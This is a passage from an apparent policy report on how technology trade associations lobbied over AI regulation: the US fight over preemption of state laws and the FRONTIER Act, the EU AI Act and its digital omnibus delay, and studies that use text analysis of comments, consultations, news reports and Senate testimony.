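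The number of state laws does not show how many of them conflict. The three frontier laws have similar requirements, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The burden is probably greater for a small company that uses AI in hiring or lending, because it may face different duties in each state and has fewer lawyers. Associations often cite such companies when opposing a law, even if the law exempts them.

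Framing AI as a race with China makes the same request sound more urgent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a list of endorsements for a proposed ban on state AI laws, promised that the measure would help the United States beat China and spare developers "inconsistent and conflicting" state rules. Companies had also been making the argument about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

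Abiri objects that a lead won by dropping safety rules would not last, because AI capabilities spread quickly. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules can encourage investment. Defenders of the rivalry frame can reply that a lead of even a few months might matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research. But the associations have offered little evidence that publishing a safety framework delays a developer by months.

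In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, says the ban would have covered all state laws aimed specifically at AI and put "essentially nothing" in their place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed it as too blunt. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, tried to save it by negotiating a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said the new version would do nothing to protect children or consumers and called it "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* recounts that after the deal fell apart, Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban. The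 Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

The 99–1 vote to remove the ban understates support for the idea. Cruz voted to remove it after the compromise failed, and soon said he would try again. Many of the 99 senators probably objected to this particular ban, or to fighting over it in a budget bill, but not to a national rule.

Trump then tried to get much the same result without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said the framework underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI. Bloomberg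 Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026) found that some industry lobbyists urged Congress to move quickly, while others doubted that it could in an election year.

Meanwhile, CCIA fought state bills one at a time. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026, and in May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont had resisted AI bills from the same legislature in 2024 and 2025, but he signed SB 5.

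Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis had doubted the original law since the day he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it once.

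EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law without authority from Congress. That is broadly right, although a court can strike down a state law that conflicts with an existing federal one. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission relied on this possibility when it proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as partly preempted. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to do this.

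### The joint letter on cyber risk

In May 2026 a group of trade associations sent the government a joint letter warning of a serious danger from advanced AI tools that find flaws in software and automate attacks, leaving defenders less time to respond (Salivio, 2026, *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination*). The signatories included BSA, TechNet and associations of community banks, chemical distributors and electrical manufacturers. Many of these groups' members would be victims of such attacks, which may be why the groups described the risk more frankly than technology associations do in most of their publications.

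In their letter, the associations asked the government to promote "voluntary development, testing, and deployment practices" for advanced AI. They also wanted better systems for handling reports of software flaws and simpler rules on reporting incidents to federal agencies. They combined a warning close to the catastrophe frame with the self-regulation frame. By early June, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. This was close to what the associations had asked for, but the administration already preferred voluntary measures, so it might have done the same without the letter.

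### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, both members of the House, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept outside audits and report serious incidents. In return, it barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office that said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would leave such laws alone, but the sponsor's own account is better evidence.)

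The draft is also the best evidence for the charge that a focus on catastrophic risk can crowd out other concerns. Along with the frontier laws, it would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content, neither of which has much to do with catastrophe. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". That was unfair, since the draft included audits, which no state yet had in force, but the audits would not have helped people worried about training data.

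The associations reacted differently to the draft. ITI praised it and looked forward to "preemptive federal AI legislation", as Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. TechNet said the draft should help Congress reach national rules and avoid a patchwork. NetChoice warned that "aggressive" audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. BSA had earlier backed a different approach. The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* lists it among the supporters of regulatory "sandboxes", which let companies test products under relaxed rules.

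| Association | What it wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **US Chamber of Commerce** | Narrow rules for high-risk uses; no unnecessary city rules on top of state law | Tomkowitz |
| **CCIA** | One national rulebook; a veto of Connecticut's SB 5 | Broadband Breakfast |
| **ITI** | A federal law that overrides state laws | Shaw |
| **TechNet** | National rules; willing to negotiate over safeguards | TechNet |
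| **NetChoice** | Weaker audit and data-sharing requirements than the June draft had | Washington Examiner |
| **BSA** | Voluntary practices for cyber risk; regulatory sandboxes | Salivio; Senate Commerce Committee |
| **Chamber of Progress** | Federal AI safety standards from the new Congress | Dille |

Preemption also drew opponents from both parties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would cover only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. States could not impose new duties on these developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting.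 They could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

It also gave the Secretary of Commerce a new power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. But Lori Trahan's office explains in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that this would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds, and that the secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A company that feared sudden action by the White House might welcome those limits.

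Groups that had disliked the June draft began to view the new bill more favourably. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the draft but endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quoted praise from nine organisations, mostly policy institutes and AI safety groups. None of the seven associations was among them. TechNet's own statement called the June draft "a constructive starting point" and welcomed the debate but did not endorse the new bill. Some safety groups still had objections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations, and another group wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

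On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws survive. That would give the technology associations much less than the chemical industry got from Congress in 2016. A floor may also be hard to apply. If a state required incident reports within a day but no audits, its law would be stricter than the federal one in one respect and weaker in another, and somebody would have to decide which parts survive.

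### Lobbying, election money and the midterms

Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The US Chamber had the most, with 91. Microsoft had 63, and ITI and Google each had 45. Companies and their associations accounted for 82% of lobbyist-client pairings. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI work in the last quarter of 2025, up 38% from a year earlier.

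These counts are a poor measure of how much lobbying effort went into AI, or of what the lobbyists wanted. Tanglis and O'Grady counted anyone whose filings mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so a lobbyist who raised the subject once in a year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else, and one who wants stricter rules counts the same as one who wants none. The federal filings also leave out lobbying in the state capitals, where the fate of SB 1047 and SB 5 was decided, and they don't capture every kind of access. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with technology companies. Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page draft four days after the aides returned. That was too soon for the trip to explain much of the text, but it could have influenced how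 the aides read it.

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their counts cannot show that lobbying had this effect, and the industry lost the Senate vote 99 to 1 in the busiest year they measured. Still, Congress passed no major AI law that year, which suited any company that wanted to avoid federal rules.

Spending on the midterm elections reflected political divisions within the AI industry, according to Bond and McDaniel (2026) in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed state AI rules, had raised more than $100 million by late 2025, as Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) report in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave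 $20 million to a group on the other side. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. Those that favoured tighter rules spent $44.4 million of it, considerably more than their opponents.

Democrats won both houses. Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered that night, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Writing the morning after the election, Hashim expected Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with compulsory testing and narrower preemption, and expected AI companies to soften their opposition. The bill would still need Trump's signature. Chamber of Progress called for safety standards in November, which fits his expectation about the industry, but CCIA was still arguing for a single national rulebook at the end of the month. The FRONTIER Act never got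 beyond committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will expire with the outgoing Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

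## Artificial intelligence in the European Union: submissions, amendments and delay

The European Union had an AI law while Congress was still arguing over a national one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it entered into force on 1 August 2024, and a second law postponed part of it in July 2026. Trade associations published their requests along the way, so readers can compare them with the text at each stage.

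The Commission writes the first draft of an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, each adopt a position on it, and the three institutions then negotiate in meetings called trilogues. The Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. The three institutions reached a deal in December 2023.

DIGITALEUROPE was the broadest of the technology associations involved. Its members in 2023 included 41 national associations and 105 companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Siemens and Airbus. CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the American association CCIA, and DOT Europe represents online companies. The associations' published papers supported regulating AI according to risk and asked for changes to the Act rather than its withdrawal.

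### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and leaves most others alone. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI that keeps certain products safe, such as surgical robots.

Under the 2021 proposal, any system meant for a use on the Act's list was high-risk, even if it played only a small part in a decision. Software that put CVs into a standard format for a recruiter might have faced the same duties as software that rejected candidates. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) wanted to keep "ancillary or trivial" uses off the list. DOT Europe (2021) wanted to limit the category to dangerous and harmful applications. The German digital association Bitkom (2022) wanted a system to count as high-risk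 only if both its sector and its intended use involved significant risk.

The Council and the Parliament then each added a filter to the high-risk category. The Council's version excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament's version covered only systems that posed a significant risk of harm, but a company that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify the authorities, who could object within three months. CCIA Europe's *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023) supported both filters and opposed the notification requirement. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) proposed combining the filters, so that a system would be high-risk only if it both posed a significant risk and materially influenced decisions. Under this proposal, companies would write down their reasoning and show it to officials on request.

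The final Act exempts a listed system from being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Companies document their own assessment and do not wait for approval, but they must register the exempted system in an EU database. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

This is very close to what DIGITALEUROPE had asked for, even in its wording. But the governments and the Parliament had each adopted a filter before DIGITALEUROPE published its paper, and negotiators were already exchanging drafts that autumn, so the association may have borrowed from them. The Parliament's own lawyers warned that the filter would create legal uncertainty, and more than a hundred civil society groups wanted to remove it.

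### Duties on general-purpose models

AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, pointed out in its *AI Act updated position* (2022) that the Commission's proposal did not mention general-purpose AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) had wanted the Act to state that a user who turned a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system was responsible for complying. For example, a bank that built a credit-scoring system on another company's model would itself have to comply.

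After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the original proposal's omission of general-purpose systems became hard to defend. The Council proposed adapting the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Parliament wanted to impose duties on the developers of all foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, regardless of the models' risk. Agence Europe reported that BSA and thirteen other organisations, including the European carmakers' association, urged the Parliament to stay close to the original proposal.

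CCIA Europe opposed a separate layer of duties for foundation models. DIGITALEUROPE accepted that developers should share information with their customers, but argued that they could not control every risk customers created. (Opponents of California's SB 1047 later made the same argument.) Both associations also used the existing-law frame to oppose a duty to summarise copyrighted training data, saying that EU copyright law already dealt with the matter.

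The associations had powerful allies in the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which proposed in November 2023 that developers of foundation models follow mandatory codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France had a leading AI start-up to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Days later, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) set out a group of technology associations' criticism that the draft rules had unclear scope and definitions.

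They lost the main argument. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

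The associations had more success on the details. Open models without systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties, though DIGITALEUROPE had wanted a wider exemption. CCIA Europe had asked for a lasting exemption for models already on the market, but their developers received only two extra years, until August 2027. It had also said that the requirement to summarise training data would mean disclosing everything on the open web and would be "impossible to meet". The Commission's template is much less demanding. For material scraped from the web, large developers list the top 10% of sites by volume of content.

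### The code of practice

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts led about a thousand participants in drafting the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act.

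CCIA Europe complained that the code placed a disproportionate burden on developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, complained that developers had privileged access, including separate workshops with the drafters. During the drafting, the drafters moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess to a list of risks to consider. That suited the companies, but the final code also calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models in many cases, which several developers probably did not want.

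The code fits the self-regulation frame only loosely, because it helps companies comply with binding duties and does not replace them. It also has limited legal force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that following the code does not give companies the presumption of legal compliance that they get from following an official EU standard. The duties on models have applied since August 2025, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office would begin enforcing them a year later.

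### The timetable and the digital omnibus

The Commission originally proposed that the AI Act should apply two years after it entered into force. In 2021 DIGITALEUROPE asked for longer, because companies would need technical standards that nobody had written yet. The Council's position allowed three years. In October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE asked for at least four. The final Act gave companies two years for the listed high-risk uses and three for AI in regulated products.

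In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In November, a day after France and Germany called for a 12-month delay, the Commission nevertheless proposed a delay in its digital omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties would have started once standards and other support were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. The Parliament and the Council made those final deadlines the fixed start dates.

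Disagreement about regulated products delayed a deal on the omnibus that had been expected in April 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

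| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| **First eight prohibited practices** | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| **Duties on new general-purpose models** | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| **Enforcement of those duties by the Commission** | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| **Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child sexual abuse material** | None | 2 December 2026 |
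| **Machine-readable marks from generative systems on the market before August 2026** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| **Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI in regulated products** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The last date is four years after the Act entered into force, the period DIGITALEUROPE had requested, but the period for the listed uses is only 40 months.

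DIGITALEUROPE also wanted relief for machines, medical devices and radio equipment, which product-safety laws already cover. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports the association's estimate that a company of about 50 people would pay €320,000 to €600,000 initially to comply, and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The omnibus ended the Act's direct application to machinery, including industrial robots. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, it may waive a requirement in the Act only where product law gives equal protection.

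The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the definition does not cover AI meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for a similar change in 2023. But legislators rejected the Commission's plan to drop registration for systems that use the high-risk filter, and only simplified the form.

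People on both sides disliked the result. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Civil society groups had called the Commission's wider package of digital changes a historic rollback of digital rights. Raposo underrates the change for machine makers, and companies that sell hiring software gained 16 months. But most of the high-risk requirements survived, so whether the omnibus becomes a rollback depends partly on whether the new dates are kept.

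### Did missing standards make the dates unworkable?

The industry answered accusations that it had lobbied for delay by saying that companies could not prepare without standards. A standard turns a general duty, such as making a system "robust", into tests and procedures that an engineer can follow.

The standards were late. The European Parliament's research service reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, more than two months after the high-risk duties were originally due to begin. DIGITALEUROPE had correctly warned in 2021 that the Act's requirements would be hard to turn into standards.

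The lack of standards did not necessarily make compliance impossible, because the standards are voluntary and a company can show in other ways that its system meets the law. The duties on general-purpose models began on time even though the Commission had not even requested standards for them. That comparison is imperfect, because those duties affect relatively few developers, many of them very large, and the code of practice gave them something to follow. A small company selling hiring software had neither their size nor a similar code. For such companies, the original date would probably have meant high costs and a lot of guesswork, which is a good argument for some delay but does not establish how long it should be.

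The industry also bears some responsibility for the gap. If standards are missing, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. DIGITALEUROPE had wanted this power "strictly limited, if not excluded", arguing that companies would find such specifications harder to use. Company employees and consultants made up more than half of the European committee writing the AI standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. That gave them influence over its work, but there is no good evidence that they slowed it down on purpose. Governments were also late in setting up national authorities, which the European Parliament and Council cited as another reason for the postponement.

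### Lobbying money, and what a match can show

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimate that the technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, 55% more than in 2021, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). Both groups want tighter limits on corporate lobbying, but they rely mainly on what companies and associations declare in the EU's transparency register, so the industry cannot easily dismiss the figure. It covers all digital policy, including competition and online content, so readers cannot tell from it how much was spent on the AI Act.

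A match between an association's request and the final text does not necessarily show that the association had influence. By 2023 the associations were mostly choosing between the Council's wording and the Parliament's. Since the final text would combine the two, an association that endorsed parts of both was likely to see some of its requests met even if its paper had no effect. Several governments also wanted to delay the timetable, and some were behind in their own preparations.

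The result also depends on which provisions a researcher picks. CCIA Europe asked legislators to keep two more uses off the high-risk list: the recommendation systems of the largest online platforms and AI meant to influence elections. The final Act left the recommendation systems off the list but included AI meant to influence elections.

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis, compares replies to the Commission's 2020 consultation with the final Act and offers an explanation that does not depend on lobbying power. Ideas that officials could write as enforceable duties, such as rules on oversight, survived more visibly than broad claims about ethics or innovation. The main disagreements cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Lake does not claim to measure influence. The pattern may still favour associations, because they can pay lawyers to put their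 requests in a form that officials can use.

The evidence of influence would be stronger if a draft had changed after an association made a request that no government or legislator had already made, and if there were a record of why the negotiators changed it. The EU institutions rarely publish working drafts during trilogues, and much of what outsiders know about the AI Act's drafts comes from leaks.

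## What text analysis of AI submissions and testimony has found

Accounts of lobbying often rely on a few prominent letters and speeches, which a writer can easily choose to suit an argument. Some researchers have instead collected many documents about AI policy and applied the same method to all of them. This makes selective quotation harder, but the researchers still have to choose the documents and decide what to look for.

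### Sources cited in comments to agencies

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources that people and organisations cited in comments to US federal agencies about AI. The researchers gathered 40 dockets (public files on proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. They included a docket only if the agency had later published a response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments, most of them under two pages long. The researchers removed these short comments and copies of mass letters, which left 2,664.

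Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then extracted the citations, whether they appeared as links, footnotes or entries in a reference list. To test it, the researchers marked up 101 documents by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of the passages and references they had marked, and about 80% of what it returned was correct. It did about equally well with links and footnotes, so its errors probably do not explain the differences between commenters. The researchers sorted the commenters into six types and classified about 26,500 citations as research articles, legal sources, government documents or websites.

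Longer comments naturally contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression to compare comments of equal length. In simplified form:

*log(expected citations) = baseline + type of commenter + 1.26 × log(words) + organisation + docket*

The last two terms account for organisations that cite heavily in everything they write, and for requests that draw more citations. Under this model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4. A business comment of typical length has about four citations, and one from a trade association or coalition has between six and seven.

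The table shows how many sources each type of commenter cited for every source a business cited in a comment of equal length. Figures in italics do not differ significantly from 1.

| Commenter | All sources | Websites | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade associations and coalitions** | 1.67 | 1.73 | *1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| **Civil society groups** | 2.32 | 2.55 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
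| **Universities** | 2.40 | *1.52* | 8.16 | *1.59* | *1.19* |
| **Government bodies** | 2.15 | *1.63* | 5.57 | 3.41 | *2.84* |
| **Individuals** | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The overall figure for associations is fairly secure, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.33 to 2.08. (The output of one of the models lists only 26 dockets for the same 2,664 comments, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

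Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations may divide the work between them. Firms rely on informal sources, mostly websites, while associations use legal and government material to address agencies. This is plausible, since associations often have lawyers. But the study compares associations with businesses in general. Showing that firms leave the legal argument to their associations would require comparing each association with its own members on the same docket.

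The paper's title refers to a distinction between "issue advocates", who narrow the choices before officials, and "honest brokers", who widen them. Tran and colleagues class businesses and trade associations as issue advocates. They class civil society groups as honest brokers because those groups cited every kind of source heavily. This reasoning is the weakest part of the study, since a campaign group can cite fifty sources that all support its own position, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their citations. Their method also does not count laws or standards that a commenter names without a link or note.

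### Information capture

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes information capture, a form of regulatory capture that can occur even when officials are determined to resist. Wagner defines information capture as the "excessive use of information and related information costs" to gain control over regulatory decisions.

US agencies must consider every comment, however long. Wagner argues that court review adds to the volume by encouraging everyone to put more on the record. Over the life of a rule, officials may receive a stream of letters, calls, technical memoranda, formal comments and petitions. Groups with little money cannot afford to read it all, so they gradually drop out, and officials then hear mainly from those who can keep going. A well-funded group can therefore wear down its opponents without persuading them, whether or not it intends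 to.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone give the AI industry this kind of control. Businesses cited less technical literature than other commenters did, when they should have cited more if they were overwhelming agencies with it. They were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. Just 38 of the 779 commenters made more than half of all self-citations, and these included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. The researchers therefore think the risk comes from a few organisations that repeatedly submit their own evidence.

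Only 7 of the 443 research papers that associations cited were by their own staff. This measure leaves out papers by an association's member companies, because it counts only authors who work for the association itself.

The study is good evidence against the claim that AI companies overwhelm agencies with scholarly references, but much weaker evidence against information capture as Wagner defines it. She was worried about the volume of material, which the study removes by holding length constant. A company could send forty pages of its own engineering detail without citing anything, and opponents would still have to pay someone to read them. The researchers excluded supplementary attachments, and calls and meetings never appear in a docket. Wagner's main examples were also rules on pollution and toxic chemicals, which involve a lot of technical detail. Campaign groups can probably keep up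 more easily with a broad request for views on AI.

Some evidence also supports her concern. Businesses were the largest group in the sample, with 709 of the 2,664 comments. When they cited their own research papers, 64% of those papers had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. However, preprints are normal in AI research, and across all the research cited, businesses were no more likely than other commenters to use them.

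### Positions in the AI Action Plan consultation

In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal computing research programme that helped run the consultation, the plan was meant to enhance "America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering companies. The request already contained the rivalry and cost frames, so respondents who wanted to please the government had a reason to repeat them. The comment period closed on 15 March, and the government published 10,068 responses.

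Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, sorted all of these with a language model and read 45 closely. The model gave each response up to two of six "worldviews", such as "accelerationist" (wants fast development and few rules) or "safety advocate" (most concerned about catastrophic risk). In an initial test, a second model agreed with it on about 85% of the worldviews. This does not show that either model was right, and the instructions settled some hard cases in advance. For example, the model had to label a comment "national security hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition.

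The paper's main finding is that the private sector is not uniform. Nearly all the companies that the researchers read closely wanted the United States to lead in AI, and many wanted federal law to override state rules. They disagreed about much of the rest:

- OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed and the removal of barriers.
- IBM and Microsoft argued that people would not adopt AI without trusting it, and favoured voluntary standards and documentation.
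- Anthropic wanted compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities if evidence showed a critical risk to national security.
- Venture capital firms, which invest in start-ups, were the most hostile to regulation. One of them, True Ventures, opposed making developers pay for harms that their customers cause.

Meta also opposed export controls on open models, while Anthropic wanted restrictions on some model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

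The close reading included six industry associations, among them the US Chamber of Commerce, BSA and Chamber of Progress. Carvão and colleagues found that the associations tried to bridge the differences by asking for consistent, voluntary standards and more investment, and that they sounded more like established technology companies than like venture capitalists. This fits the earlier evidence that associations settle on wording most members can accept, though six submissions is a small sample. The statistics on all 10,068 responses can't be used to check this finding, because they group trade associations under "civil society" with individuals, universities, campaign groups and companies outside technology.

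Associations from different industries disagreed more sharply. In responses selected by Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the Business Roundtable wanted strong federal preemption and narrow rules, while the News/Media Alliance complained that AI companies were training models on publishers' work without permission and wanted safeguards against "abusive dominance by Big Tech". The Alliance's members supply material that AI companies want to use for free.

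People chose whether to reply, and some sent copies of the same letter, so the responses are not the representative snapshot of American opinion that Carvão and colleagues call them. In their own collection of comments, Tran and colleagues found nearly identical letters from an animation artist and a small business owner, both objecting to AI companies' demands on copyright. They removed such copies, whereas Carvão's team discarded only responses that were unserious, off-topic or too vague. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compared AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents differed greatly and linked the differences to outreach, the design of the consultation and local concerns. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the replies and firms about 24%.

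### Arguments in news reports and Senate hearings

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news articles to find out how companies and governments weaken AI regulation and how they justify it. They drew 25 articles at random from 100 that experts had collected while discussing regulatory capture. They selected another 75, all Reuters reports, from a systematic search around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025.

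Two researchers read each article and marked any of 27 "mechanisms of capture" they found, from lobbying to research funding. At first they marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common in 35. They then discussed every disagreement until they agreed or dropped the label. This was a reasonable way to correct mistakes, but a different team might have settled on different labels.

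About half the articles contained at least one argument against regulation. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in a race.

| Argument | Articles collected by experts (25) | Reuters articles (75) |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulation stifles innovation** | 24% | 13% |
| **Red tape** | 28% | 11% |
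| **Competitiveness** | 24% | 8% |
| **Inconsistent rules** | 12% | 5% |

The Reuters column is the better guide, because the experts deliberately collected articles about capture. The choice of sample mattered even more for lobbying, which the researchers found in 40% of the experts' articles but 3% of the Reuters ones. Lobbying on AI was already widespread in those years, so press reports are a poor measure of it.

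The doubt frame is missing from the list of arguments partly because Birhane and colleagues counted playing down a risk as a mechanism of capture, not as an argument. They also use "capture" broadly, so a company that lobbies openly for a sensible correction to a bill would be marked for lobbying. They call capture an emergency but state that their study does not measure its extent or causes.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) read the record of six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped short passages into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect the country's values and its lead.

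Her best evidence concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he hoped AI would one day help with climate change and cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

The evidence that senators took these ideas from the industry is less convincing. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Her three themes also leave out the calls for rules, including Altman's proposal to license the most capable models.

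Leach writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Her list places eight of the 21 only in that category, though it also counts several academics and former employees as industry. The only trade associations were the News Media Alliance and the National Association of Broadcasters, which spoke about journalism. The hearings therefore show how AI companies described their technology, but not how their trade associations did.

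### Why the findings seem to conflict

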